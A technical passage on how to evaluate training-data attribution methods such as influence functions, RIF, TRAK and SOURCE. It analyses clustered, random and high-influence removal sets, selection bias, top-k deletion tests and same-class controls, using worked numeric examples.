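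When the deleted points are not copies, losing their curvature can also change the direction in which the parameters move. In another constructed example, Koh and colleagues drew 120 points in 60 dimensions and picked the 120 pairs for which the IF and NS parameter changes differed most in direction. They then solved for a query on which the two forecasts were nearly uncorrelated and, for some pairs, had opposite signs. Because they searched for both the pairs and the query, the example shows that such failures are possible but not that they are common.

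One clear advantage of clustered sets over random ones is that their effects are easier to measure. In the earlier calculation with noisy retraining, random sets of 100 points limited a perfect method to a correlation of about 0.45. If the scores within each cluster have a pairwise correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the summed effects rises from 10 to √(100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1), or about 33, and the perfect method's expected correlation rises to 0.86. An experimenter with a noisy model can therefore learn more from 100 clustered deletions than from 100 random ones of the same size.

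### Second-order corrections

In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) try to forecast a group's joint effect without computing a full Newton step. They keep the total weight of the data constant by shifting the deleted points' weight to the remaining points. If the group makes up a share p of the data, this changes the first-order forecast to IF/(1 − p), which already corrects the error shared by random sets of the same size. They then add a term that depends on how much the group's average curvature differs from that of the whole data set.

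For k copies and no penalty, working through their formula gives

IF/(1 − p) × (1 + (kh − p)/(1 − p))

When the group supplies its proportional share of the curvature, kh equals p and the last factor is 1. For the 25 copies in a data set of 1,000 points, the corrected forecast is 76% of the true effect, compared with 50% for IF. For the 50 copies that supply 90% of the curvature, it is 20%, compared with 10% for IF. The correction therefore helps most with moderate clusters, and it still greatly underestimates the effect when a removal set takes away almost all the curvature in a direction.

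Basu and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, removing random groups of several sizes from 10,000 synthetic points. For a misclassified test point, the second-order forecasts correlated better with the true effects than the first-order forecasts did. On MNIST, with half the training data removed, the correlation improved by over 55%. Neither kind of forecast was good across different groups in deep neural networks. The synthetic result is weak evidence about clusters because a random group's share of the curvature is close to its share of the data, which leaves the second-order term little to correct.

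Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct a different part of the forecast. They keep the IF estimate of the parameter change, u, but allow for the curvature of the quantity f that the experimenter measures:

predicted effect = (gradient of f)ᵀu + ½ uᵀH_f u

where H_f is the Hessian of f. Because u is a sum over the deleted points, the last term splits into contributions from pairs of points. Two points contribute a large positive amount when their deletions push the parameters in similar directions and f curves upwards along them.

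They tested it on six combinations of data set and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9. They built groups of highly similar points, retrained without each group, and measured the change in average loss on held-out data. The rank correlation of IF was strong on MNIST but close to zero on the harder combinations. Adding the pair term gave the highest correlation on all six, with gains of up to 0.67. The parameter correction from Basu and colleagues was unstable. Summed scores from TRAK and from TracIn, a method that compares gradients at points saved during training, did about as well as IF.

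These gains depend on the choice of f. If f is a linear model's raw score on a query, H_f is zero and the pair term vanishes, so the forecast for the 25 copies is still only half the true effect. Clustering may also not be the only cause of IF's poor results. Average held-out loss is often near its minimum at the trained parameters, so its gradient, which a first-order forecast depends on, is small. This could happen with random groups too, but Heo and colleagues built the groups in this comparison from similar points. Testing random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the failure comes from similarity.

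### What can go wrong with the groups

The points in a removal set grouped by one feature or by distance may not resemble one another in any way that affects the model. The examples below are calculations from simple assumptions, not published measurements.

The one-feature recipe works poorly when many points have the same value. In the Enron data set of spam and ordinary emails, which both Koh and colleagues and Rubinstein and Hopkins use, each feature records the use of one word, and most emails do not contain most words. Suppose a word appears in 2% of the 4,137 emails. A random centre then has a 98% chance of lacking the word, in which case about 4,050 emails tie as its nearest neighbours. If the software breaks ties at random, the "cluster" is just a random set. If it breaks them by position in the file, the set is the first k emails without the word, so different rare words produce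 almost the same set. If the file also lists all the spam first, each of these sets is all spam. Even when the centre contains the word, a set with 5% of the data, or 207 emails, must include at least 124 that lack it, because only about 83 emails contain it. Neither published recipe specifies a rule for ties. Breaking them at random and drawing centres only from points with a non-zero value avoids most of these problems.

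Even without ties, points chosen for being close in one feature may not supply a disproportionate share of the curvature. Suppose the feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every point has the same weight in the Hessian. Each point then supplies curvature in that feature's direction in proportion to the square of its feature value. The 5% of points nearest to a centre at 0 supply almost none of this curvature, the 5% nearest to a centre at 1 supply about 5%, like a random set, and the 5% nearest to a centre at 2.5 supply more than a fifth. Random centres are rarely as extreme as 2.5, so most one-feature sets are mild tests. With 2,048 features, the chosen points may also be almost random in the other 2,047.

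When groups are chosen by distance over all the features, one feature can dominate because of its units. Suppose the centre of a group is a person aged 30 with an income of $40,000. Person A is 70 and earns $40,100, and person B is 31 and earns $41,000. With income in dollars, A is nearer, at a distance of about 108 compared with 1,000 for B. With income in thousands of dollars, B is nearer, at about 1.4 compared with 40 for A. A logistic regression without a penalty makes the same predictions in either unit, but the choice of unit changes which points are removed. One remedy is whitening, which rescales and combines the features so that they have equal spread and no correlation. Whitening also suits the purpose because the overlap between two points in least squares is xᵢᵀH⁻¹xⱼ, and multiplying by H⁻¹ makes a similar adjustment for the spread of the data. But whitening also enlarges directions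 that contain little except noise.

With many features, the points nearest a chosen centre may be almost as far away as the average point. If 2,048 features are independent with standard deviation 1, two random points are about 64 apart. Distances from a typical centre have a standard deviation of less than 1, so the nearest of 9,600 points is about 61 away, only 5% closer than average. The nearest points also tend to be those closest to the overall mean, which are relatively near to everything. Different centres can therefore select many of the same points, and these tend to have low leverage. The problem should be milder with features from a pretrained image network, which are far from independent. Experimenters can check for it by comparing the average distance within each removal set with the average over random pairs.

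Clusters also tend to contain mostly one class. The DogFish data set has 1,800 images of dogs and fish, and a logistic regression classifies them with about 98% accuracy, so a cluster of similar images will usually be all dogs or all fish. Deleting one therefore shifts the class balance, as deleting a within-class random set does, and a method can again reach a good rank correlation by predicting only that shift. To separate the effect of similarity from that of class balance, an experimenter can compare the retraining effect of deleting each cluster with that of deleting a random control set that has the same number of points from each class.

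Class labels matter for joint effects as well. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that the contribution of a pair to their correction is

(ŷₐ − yₐ)(ŷ_b − y_b) × (similarity of the two points' features)

where the similarity takes account of the curvature of both the training loss and f. Two similar points with the same label make a positive contribution, and two with opposite labels make a negative one. A cluster with mixed labels can therefore lose a lot of curvature and still have a small effect, because its gradients and pair contributions cancel.

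### When a method uses the same clusters

Some attribution methods cluster the training data to save computation. If an experimenter builds removal sets from the same clusters, the test may miss the error that the method's clustering introduces.

Badó and Fenech (2026), in *Clustered Influence Functions*, group the training points by gradient. For each cluster c they compute the average gradient ḡ_c and solve once for r_c = H⁻¹ḡ_c, using an approximate Hessian with a small term added for stability. To forecast the effect of any removal set, they count how many of its points come from each cluster and add up the stored results:

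sum over clusters of n_c × r_c

This method replaces each point's gradient with its cluster's average. If the removal set is exactly one whole cluster, this causes no error, because the average multiplied by the number of points is the sum. If the set is only part of the cluster, the error can be large. Suppose a cluster has four one-dimensional gradients, 1, 2, 3 and 6, with an average of 3. For the whole cluster, the method uses 4 × 3 = 12, which is correct. For any two points, it uses 6, although the true sum is 3 for the two smallest and 9 for the two largest. Samples of the same size from one cluster all get the same forecast, so the method cannot rank them.

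The result therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter chooses the points to remove. The method looks as accurate as ordinary IF when whole gradient clusters are removed, but much less accurate when the experimenter removes random samples from inside those clusters, as in Koh and colleagues' last step, and the clusters match the method's own.

*Clustered Influence Functions* is meant for jobs such as cross-validation and data debugging, which may need forecasts for thousands of subsets. Badó and Fenech tested it on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs, using 150 subsets from a workload of folds, the parts into which cross-validation splits a data set. For ResNet-18, the stored results cut computing time from 75.0 to 5.4 hours, with a rank correlation of 0.75, which rose to 0.94 with 50 clusters. For two older networks, LeNet and AlexNet, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.99.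 The method's target is the ordinary IF forecast, so a good match with it would not show that the forecasts match the results of retraining.

Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, assign one score to each group of training points instead of to each point. They form the groups at random or by k-means on the raw features, the trained model's internal representations, or gradients. They take the gradients with respect to the activations just before the final layer, not the parameters. They whiten the inputs to k-means and try group sizes from 1 to 1,024.

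For influence functions, a group's score is exactly the sum of its members' scores, so deleting whole groups would again reveal no error from grouping. Deleting half of a group would reveal such an error, because the method scores the group only as a whole.

In Ley and colleagues' retraining test, however, each version of the method deleted its own highest-scoring groups until 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training points were gone, so the test did not compare forecasts on a shared set of clusters. The best version was the one whose deletions lowered test accuracy most. Groups based on gradients beat the other groupings, and groups of up to 64 points did roughly as much damage as individually chosen points while using a fraction of the compute. The highest-scoring random groups of 64 contained about equal numbers of points with positive and negative scores, so deleting a random group removes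 harmful points along with helpful ones. The highest-scoring gradient group contained only points with positive scores. This is good evidence that gradient clusters help to select influential data with less compute, but it does not test whether the group scores have the right size or order the other groups correctly.

### Groups that occur naturally

Koh and colleagues also tested two collections of natural groups, using logistic regression.

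One set of groups came from a task in which a model reads a sentence and predicts whether a chemical causes a disease. The training labels came from 28 labelling functions, simple rules that either label a sentence or abstain. Software had produced these functions from people's written explanations of their judgements. For each function, Koh and colleagues deleted all the sentences it had labelled and retrained the model. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects on test loss was 1.

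Much of the ranking behind this perfect score may reflect group size and class. Each function gives only positive labels or only negative ones, so deleting its group changes the class balance, and functions that label more sentences change it more. Koh and colleagues found that a function's influence grew with the number of sentences it labelled but was unrelated to the share it labelled correctly. Deleting a group also left copies of some of its sentences in the training data. If several functions labelled the same sentence, the data contained one copy for each function, with the weight divided equally among them. Deleting one function's group removed only its own copy, so a sentence labelled by three functions kept two-thirds of its weight. In this respect the natural groups resemble samples from a cluster, because exact copies of many features remain after the deletion.

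The other collection came from MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs for training models to classify whether the second sentence agrees with the first, contradicts it or is neutral. Each of 380 crowdworkers wrote the second sentences for some of the pairs, and Koh and colleagues deleted one worker's pairs at a time. The rank correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genres of the test sentences. Group size does not explain these correlations, because a worker's number of examples did not predict their influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the data, and had a positive influence on fiction but a negative one on the test set as a whole.

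The crowdworker result is the more informative of the two, though the setting was favourable to influence functions. The model, which reached only 50.4% test accuracy, had just 600 features for almost 400,000 examples. Average leverage was therefore very low, and one worker's examples would supply most of the curvature in a direction only if they were very unusual. A similar group could be much harder to forecast in a model with thousands of features and only a few thousand training points, where one contributor may supply nearly all the examples of some pattern.

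## Shared sets drawn from high-influence points

Random and clustered sets can miss the training points that matter most to a query. Finding those points requires a score, which usually comes from an attribution method. In the tests below, one scoring rule picks the removal sets, and every method then predicts the effects of deleting those same sets.

### Two published recipes

Koh and colleagues choose six queries for each data set: three random test points, which represent the average case, and the three test points with the highest loss, which matter most to a developer looking for the cause of errors. For each query, they rank the training points by influence on its loss and draw removal sets in three ranges of size. The last column of this table is a calculation that assumes normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

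| Set sizes (share of the data) | Number of sizes | Pool to draw from | Average score in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% to 2.5% | 33 | Top 3.75% | 2.18 |
| 0.25% to 10% | 33 | Top 15% | 1.55 |
| 0.25% to 25% | 34 | Top 37.5% | 1.01 |

Koh and colleagues draw each removal set uniformly at random from a pool 1.5 times as large as the largest set in its range. They then do the same at the other end of the ranking. With 100 sizes, six queries and two ends, this produces 1,200 of the 1,700 removal sets they build for most datasets.

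Rubinstein and Hopkins use a simpler recipe. For a set of size k, they:

1. score every training point with the standard influence function (IF);
2. take the 2k points with the highest scores;
3. delete a random half of them.

The high-influence removal sets come in 40 sizes, from 0.1% to 5% of the data, and are drawn from four rankings: the most positive and most negative influence on test loss, and the most positive and most negative influence on test predictions.

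Both recipes include a random draw because, if each set were just the top k points, it would contain all the smaller sets. With random halves, a smaller set shares on average only half of its points with a larger one. The draw also produces different combinations of points, so a method is tested on more than one fixed sequence of sets.

However, drawing random halves does little to separate the effect of set size from that of average influence. As k grows, the pool reaches further down the ranking. If the scores are normally distributed, the average score falls from about 3.2 in the smallest sets to 1.8 in the largest, so a change in accuracy between small and large sets could come from either. A method could also rank the 40 sets from one end of the ranking almost perfectly just by counting their points. In a data set of 9,600 points, the summed score grows by about 15 between the two largest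 sizes, while the random draw typically shifts it by only about 6.

Koh and colleagues designed their three ranges to deal with this problem. Within a range, every set comes from the same pool, so the expected average score stays the same as the size changes. Sets of the same size from different ranges have different expected averages. In a data set of 20,000 points, a set of 400 has an expected summed score of 872 if it comes from the narrowest pool and 404 if it comes from the widest. A set of 800 from the widest pool has an expected sum of 809, which is still below 872, so ranking sets by size no longer ranks them by summed score.

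### Positive and negative sets

Deleting a positive set should raise the loss on a query, because its points help the model on that query, and deleting a negative set should lower the loss. Koh and colleagues found that IF tended to underestimate the effects of their sets, except for sets with a negative effect on test loss.

The shape of the loss explains the exception. IF underestimates how far the parameters move, then approximates the loss as a straight line. Logistic loss curves upwards, so a straight line underestimates rises and overestimates falls. Both errors make the forecast too small for a positive set, but they have opposite effects for a negative set.

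Suppose a query has a raw score of 0, so the model gives each class a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69, and IF forecasts half the true change in the score. Positive changes in this table favour the correct class.

| True change in the raw score | True change in loss | IF forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | +3.33 | +1.00 |
| −2 | +1.43 | +0.50 |
| +2 | −0.57 | −0.50 |
| +4 | −0.67 | −1.00 |

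The forecast for a score change of +2 looks accurate only because the two errors nearly cancel. For a change of +4, IF forecasts a fall larger than the original loss, which is impossible. The asymmetry disappears if the experimenter measures the raw score instead of the loss. It is also weaker for a badly misclassified query, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line. This agrees with Koh and colleagues' plots, which show more curvature for typical test points than for the one with the highest loss.

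Pooling positive and negative sets inflates rank correlations, as pooling classes does, and the remedy is again to compute a separate correlation for each group. If half the sets are positive and half negative, a method that predicts +1 for every positive set and −1 for every negative set has a rank correlation of 0.87, although it cannot rank the sets within either group.

### The bias from selecting with one method's scores

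A point can get a high score because deleting it has a large effect, or because the method overestimates that effect. Sets drawn from the top of a ranking contain both kinds of point, so the method that made the ranking will tend to overestimate the effect of deleting these sets. The following derivation gives the size of this bias under simple assumptions.

Let each score be the true effect plus an error, s = t + e. Suppose t and e are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variance. Among all the points with a given score, the average true effect is then exactly half the score, because t and e are interchangeable in the sum. If the error variance is not equal to the variance of the true effects, the half becomes

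variance of t / (variance of t + variance of e)

If the true effects and errors of 10,000 training points both have a standard deviation of 1, the top 200 scores average 3.42, but the true effects of those points average only 1.71. For a random half of the 200, the predicted total effect is about 342, while the true total is about 171. Drawing a random half does not reduce the bias, because all 200 points were selected for their high scores.

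A second method doesn't have this problem if its errors are independent of the first method's. Its errors on the 200 points still average zero, so its forecast is about 171. This is true even if the second method is much worse overall. Here Method 1 picks the sets, and Method 2's errors have three times the standard deviation of Method 1's.

| Removal sets of 100 points | Typical error of Method 1 | Typical error of Method 2 |
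|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 30 |
| Random halves of Method 1's top 200 | 171 | 30 |

Selection also changes rank correlations. If the two methods are equally accurate, each with an error standard deviation of 1, and all the sets have the same size, both methods have an expected correlation of 0.71 with the truth on random sets. On sets drawn from Method 1's top 200 points, the correlation falls to 0.32 for Method 1 but only to 0.60 for Method 2. Method 1's scores for those points are all high and differ little, so they provide little information for ranking the sets.

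Real methods often share errors, for example because they use the same gradients and approximate Hessian. If the errors of two equally accurate methods have a correlation of 0.8, Method 2 also overestimates the effect of removing sets that Method 1 selected, forecasting 1.8 times the true effect. Selecting with IF therefore gives similar methods such as RIF a smaller advantage than it gives a method built on different principles.

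IF's tendency to underestimate effects can hide the selection bias. Suppose each IF score equals half the true effect plus an error whose standard deviation is half that of the true effects. The forecasts are then correct on average for sets drawn from the top of the IF ranking. In a plot of forecasts against retraining effects, IF would appear to have the right scale, although it halves every effect and adds noise.

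In a logistic regression with an exact Hessian, IF's errors depend mostly on curvature, so selecting points by IF score has a different effect than it would if the errors were random. Suppose deleting point A alone has an effect of 10 and deleting point B alone has an effect of 7, and their leverages are 0.5 and 0.1. IF gives A a score of about 5 and B a score of about 6.3, so it ranks B higher. Among points with similar true effects, IF ranks highest those whose effects it underestimates least. Sets chosen with IF therefore make it look more accurate than sets chosen by true effect would.

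Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed RIF but chose their sets with the standard IF, saying they wanted to keep the benchmark comparable with that of Koh and colleagues. This also makes their comparison more convincing, because the preference for low leverage and the partial cancellation of errors both favour IF on these sets. How the sets were chosen is therefore unlikely to explain why RIF's forecasts were more accurate.

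### Three remedies

An experimenter can select points with a neutral score that none of the tested methods uses. In least squares, this score can be the exact effect of deleting each point alone, which takes little computation. For larger models, it can be, for example, the similarity between a training point's features and the query's. Errors in a neutral score do not bias the comparison if they are independent of the tested methods' errors. If the score is only weakly related to the true effects, the sets will differ little from random ones.

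Random selection is the most neutral option because no attribution method influences which points are deleted. In one test, *LoRIF* draws 50 of 1,024 training sequences uniformly before computing any attribution, deletes them one at a time from the training data of a small GPT-2, and compares the results with forecasts for 487 queries. However, for any one query, there is about a 60% chance that the 50 sequences include none of its ten most influential ones.

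Another remedy is to pool the top-ranked points from all the methods and draw the removal sets from the pool. Each method then overestimates the influence of the points it contributed, so the bias is the same for equally accurate methods. The forecasts are still wrong in scale, though the bias shrinks as the number of methods grows. Near-duplicate methods are a problem because, if three of four methods are variants of IF, the pool mostly reflects the errors those three share.

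Experimenters can also compute the selection scores on a separate model, trained from a different random start, and compute the forecasts on the model under test. This removes errors specific to one training run but not errors the method makes on every run. It does not help with a logistic regression trained to convergence on the same data, because both runs reach the same minimum. In that case, the second model would have to train on partly different data.

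The table continues the example of two equally accurate methods with independent errors. It assumes that no point is on both methods' lists and that, for the separate model, half of the error variance is specific to the run.

| Scores used for selection | Method 1's forecast ÷ true effect | Method 2's forecast ÷ true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Method 1, same model | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Method 1, separate model | 1.5 | 1.0 |
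| Joined pool from both methods | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Neutral score with independent errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A joined pool is enough for ranking similar methods, but judging the scale of their forecasts requires a neutral score.

### Why the top points may not form the most influential set

Even perfect scores for single points do not always identify the set with the largest joint effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, study how to find the set of at most k points whose deletion most changes a chosen quantity. They prove that picking the highest-scoring points can fail to find this set, even in linear regression.

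With IF scores, it can fail even for a single point, as with points A and B. Hu and colleagues therefore correct the scores for leverage, which makes them exact for single deletions in linear regression. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) also searches for the worst set using essentially RIF. The remaining failures come from interactions between points, which no additive score can represent.

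Hu and colleagues use one construction for their proofs. All the labels lie exactly on a linear function of the features, except at two points, which miss it by ε and pε. If those points have features x₁ and xₙ, the query is at

(x₁ + p·xₙ) / (1 + p)

For this query, deleting any other single point either has no effect or moves the prediction in the opposite direction. The ranking therefore depends on the two unusual points, and changing p changes their relative effects.

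For their amplification theorem, Hu and colleagues include c copies of each unusual point, with c at least 2, and give one kind of point more leverage than the other. They prove that for some p, the low-leverage copies have larger effects when deleted one at a time, but the high-leverage copies have the larger effect when deleted together. This happens because joint effects grow steeply when a group supplies most of the curvature in its direction, as shown by the copies formula in the discussion of clustered sets.

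For example, suppose a model predicts the sum of the averages of two lists. List A contains 0, 12 and 12, and list B contains eight 0s and two 27s, so the prediction is 8 + 5.4 = 13.4. We want to lower the prediction as much as possible by deleting two numbers.

| Deleted | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|
| One 12 | −2.0 |
| One 27 | −2.4 |
| One 12 and one 27 | −4.4 |
| Both 27s | −5.4 |
| Both 12s | −8.0 |

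The two 27s have the largest individual effects, but the two 12s have the largest joint effect because deleting them leaves only one number in list A. Hu and colleagues suggest using second-order approximations to detect amplification better. In this example, IF gives forecast falls of 2.7 for the 12s and 4.3 for the 27s. Adding the second-order term raises these to 4.4 and 5.2, which are closer to each other but still in the wrong order, while the Newton step (NS) is exact.

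Cancellation is the opposite problem. Hu and colleagues prove that if the two unusual points have any overlap in curvature, there is some p for which they have the two largest single effects but deleting both has a smaller effect than deleting just one. Their construction needs only five points. Suppose we fit a straight line to the values 30, 0, 0, 0 and 60 at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and use it to predict the value at position 2/3, again aiming to lower the prediction.

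| Positions deleted | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | |
| −2 | 18 | −4 |
| 2 | −3 | −25 |
| 1 | 31.1 | +9.1 |
| −2 and 2 | 0 | −22 |
| 1 and 2 | −15 | −37 |

Only the points at 2 and −2 lower the prediction when deleted alone. But once the point at 2 is gone, the high value at −2 tilts the line downwards to the right and helps keep the prediction low, so deleting it as well undoes part of the fall. The best point to delete along with the point at 2 is the point at 1, which ranks last of all five when deleted alone. With the 60 at position 2 gone, the 0 at position 1 is the main thing that stops the line from falling steeply.

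*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes it as a form of masking when such a point's single effect hides it. The paper also explains that greedy selection, which adds one point at a time and never removes any, can fail because the best set of one size may not contain the best set of a smaller size. In the example with two lists, the best single deletion is a 27, but the best pair does not include a 27.

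Hu and colleagues also analyse an adaptive version of greedy selection, which refits the model and recalculates all the scores after each deletion. In the straight-line example, it first deletes the point at 2, after which the point at 1 has the largest effect, so it finds the best pair. Their proof covers pairs in which cancellation occurs and requires the most influential point to belong to the best pair. The adaptive version still fails in the example with two lists, because it starts with a 27. An experimenter could use it to build shared removal sets, but each set of size k would need about k rounds of training, with every model in the average retrained in each round.

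Drawing a random half of the top 2k points addresses only one of these failures. With k = 2, the pool for the two lists is both 27s and both 12s, so one draw in six produces the two 12s. For the straight line, the pool contains every point except the one at position 1, so this method can never draw the most influential pair. High accuracy on high-influence sets therefore does not establish the worst-case error, since the hardest sets may lie outside the pool.

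### Interaction-aware influence functions

The pair term that Heo and colleagues add to IF, described earlier for clustered sets, also changes which points look worth deleting. Suppose a group of similar points harms a query. Each point's first-order forecast is a fall of 1 in the loss, and every pair, including a point paired with itself, contributes 0.05 to the pair sum. The forecast for deleting k of them is then

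−k + ½ × 0.05 × k²

With the pair term, the predicted change in loss is −7.5 for 10 points, −10 for 20 and zero for 40. IF predicts falls of 10, 20 and 40. The loss can fall only by a limited amount, and the pair term accounts for this by shrinking the predicted benefit of deleting many similar points.

When the loss curves upwards, the pair term is never negative, so it makes forecast rises larger for positive sets and forecast falls smaller for negative ones. This corrects the straight-line error in the earlier table of positive and negative effects, but not the error in the parameter change. For a true score change of +2, the term moves the forecast from −0.50 to about −0.38, further from the true −0.57, because it removes one of two errors that had partly cancelled. For a change of +4, it moves the forecast from −1.00 to −0.50, closer to the true −0.67.

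The pair term can also rank points when IF cannot. Hu and colleagues point out that the gradient of the total training loss is zero at the trained parameters, so every IF score for that loss is zero and the top k points are arbitrary. The pair term still distinguishes between the points because the curvature is not zero.

To test forecasts, Heo and colleagues built 50 removal sets for each combination of data and model. Each set contained a random training point and the 399 others with the most similar predicted class probabilities, or the 99 most similar in their smallest data set. They did not use attribution scores to choose these sets, so the gains in rank correlation of up to 0.67 reported earlier are free of the selection bias described above. However, those gains do not show how the estimator performs on high-influence sets.

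They used attribution scores for a different task, choosing data to train on. Starting from an empty set S, their algorithm repeatedly adds the point i with the lowest value of

−(gradient of f)ᵀuᵢ + u_SᵀH_f uᵢ + ½ uᵢᵀH_f uᵢ

where f is a loss to be minimised, uᵢ is the IF parameter change for point i, and u_S is the sum of those changes over the points already chosen. The middle term penalises points that resemble earlier choices. Ordinary IF selection uses only the first term and takes the top k.

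For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they selected between 500 and 5,000 images from a pool of 5,000 and trained a small neural network from scratch on the selection. IF selection gave a higher test loss than random selection, while the version with the pair term beat every other method they compared. When the selection was small, the images chosen by IF came from only a few classes. The pair term kept the classes about as varied as in a random sample.

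Heo and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Each method chose 13,534 training examples for each of seven tasks, 5% of a pool of about 270,000. The GSM8K column gives the percentage of school mathematics problems the model answered correctly.

| Selection method | Average score over seven tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.00 | 46.75 |
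| IF | 57.31 | 19.35 |
| IF with the pair term | 66.85 | 52.69 |

IF selection scored below random selection on six of the seven tasks, although the differences on two of them were less than half a point. GSM8K accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in the average. Without it, random selection averages 65.7 and IF selection 63.6. Selection with the pair term beat random selection on all seven tasks. The term added about 50 seconds of computing per task to a pipeline that took 31 GPU-hours.

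These experiments measure how useful the chosen points are for training, but they don't test the effect of deleting those points from a full training set. A redundant selection is bad for training because it leaves out most of what the model needs to learn. Deleting the same selection could have a very large effect, because there may be no similar points left to compensate. The results do suggest that removal sets from the top of an IF ranking often consist of similar points from a few classes. Such sets combine high influence with the lost curvature and shifted class balance of clustered sets, so comparing them only with random sets cannot separate the effects of these three factors.

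## Letting each method choose what to delete

A top-k deletion test removes the k training points that each method ranks highest for a query, then retrains the model without them. The method whose deletions do the most damage scores best, and damage usually means that the prediction flips from correct to incorrect. Because retraining measures the actual damage, overestimating the effect of the deleted points doesn't improve a method's score.

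### The SOURCE protocol

Bae and colleagues used this kind of test to evaluate SOURCE, their attribution method. SOURCE follows a training point's effect through the training run instead of working only from the finished model. It splits the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, so it needs only six saved copies of the model.

For each data set, they:

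1. train the model on all the data with five random seeds, and pick 100 test examples that all five models classify correctly;
2. for each query and method, delete the k training points that the method scores as most helpful to the correct prediction, starting with the smallest of six values of k;
3. retrain with three seeds and check whether the new models misclassify the query on average;
4. if they do, count the query as flipped and stop testing it, and otherwise move on to the next k.

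The resulting curve shows the share of queries flipped by deleting at most k points. Each method needs up to 100 × 6 × 3 = 1,800 training runs, though stopping early saves some. Methods that delete different points can't share retrained models, so testing SOURCE, four other methods and a random control can take 10,800 runs per data set. For the LDS on CIFAR-10, Bae and colleagues trained only 2,000 models for all methods and queries.

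Because testing stops at the first flip, the curve can only rise. If retraining noise gave each query an independent 2% chance of misclassification at each of the six values of k, about 11% of queries would count as flipped by the end even if the deletions did nothing. Joint deletions can also partly cancel, as the straight-line example showed, so a query that flips at one k might recover at the next, but it would still count as flipped. A control set goes through the same six rounds, so a method's lead over the control is more informative than its flip rate alone.

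Bae and colleagues ran the test on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and RotatedMNIST (handwritten digits at several angles). SOURCE flipped more queries than IF, TRAK, TracIn and representation similarity, which ranks training points by how closely their internal features in the network match the query's. Its lead was larger on RotatedMNIST, where the model learned four angles first and a fifth afterwards, and the task was to trace its behaviour to data from the first stage. IF and TRAK cannot separate the two stages.

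### What earns a win

To do well on this test, a method has to find a few points that matter a lot. The test doesn't measure whether the method predicts the size of the effect correctly, or whether it recognises harmful points, which are at the other end of the ranking. The order of the points within the top k doesn't matter because the experimenter deletes them all together, and points ranked below the largest k tested don't affect the result.

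Counting flips also discards most of the information about damage. A query's margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so its prediction flips when the margin falls below zero. Here are four invented queries.

| Margin before deletion | Fall after Method 1's deletion | Fall after Method 2's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.5 |
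| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| **Flipped** | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

Method 1 lowers the margins by 16 in total and Method 2 by 9.5, yet Method 2 ranks higher. Reporting the average fall in margin would show Method 1's larger effect. This needs no extra training, except where early stopping has skipped the larger deletions.

### The choice of control

Some predictions flip after almost any large deletion, so a flip rate needs a control set for comparison. The obvious control is a set of k random points from the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, so a random 1,000 include only about 100 from the query's class.

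Deleting 1,000 random images from the query's own class, by contrast, removes a fifth of that class. By the earlier calculation for logistic regression, this lowers the log-odds of the class by about 0.22 for every query. That shift alone can flip the predictions for queries with small margins, and a method needs only the query's label to produce it.

Suppose deleting the points a method selects flips the predictions for 17 of 100 queries, while deleting random points flips 2 if they are drawn from the whole data set and 14 if they are drawn from the query's class. Compared with the whole-data-set control, the method appears to have found the points behind 15 predictions. It beats the same-class control by only three queries, which could easily be chance, because both of those flip rates have a standard error of almost four percentage points. Bae and colleagues used the same-class control.

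### Restricting every method to one class

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* applies the same idea to the methods themselves, letting them delete only training points with the query's label. The paper takes this rule from Singla and colleagues (2023) and justifies it by citing Hanawa and colleagues' *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (2021) as evidence that some methods tend to pick points from the query's class. Random selection under this rule is the same-class control.

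The paper's own methods score a set of training points by how much the uncertainty about the query's prediction depends on that set. They measure uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model built here from the trained network's gradients. InfoLoss starts with all the data and repeatedly deletes the point whose removal increases uncertainty the most. InfoGain starts with no data and repeatedly adds the point that reduces uncertainty the most. A third method approximates InfoGain to search large data sets faster.

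| Data and model | Queries | Points deleted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (a quarter of the data), small network | 100 | 50 to 300 | All three information methods flip the most at every size; IF is closest |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 100 | 200 to 1,200 | The information methods lead, but TRAK's curve mostly overlaps theirs |
| RTE, the language model BERT | 50 | 20 to 120 | IF tends to lead at smaller sizes; InfoLoss and InfoGain catch up at larger ones |

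The same-class rule could change such a ranking. Suppose deleting a random point from the query's class lowers the margin by 1 unit on average, deleting a well-chosen point from that class lowers it by 3, and deleting a point from any other class has no effect. Method 1 chooses well within the class, but 70% of its deletions are from other classes, so it averages 0.9 units per point. Method 2 deletes random points from the class and averages 1, so it ranks higher when the methods can choose from all the data. Under the same-class rule, Method 1 ranks higher because its average rises to 3 while Method 2's stays at 1.

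The same-class rule probably helps the information methods more than IF or TRAK. The Gaussian process computes uncertainty without using labels, so a high-scoring point may either help or harm the query. Deleting a harmful point raises the margin, but a method does well on this test when its deletions lower the margin. *Datamodels* found that the most helpful training images for a query tend to come from its own class and the most harmful from other classes. A same-class pool therefore leaves out many of the harmful points that an unsigned score might select. The Bayesian paper says that the restriction may amplify its methods' strong results.

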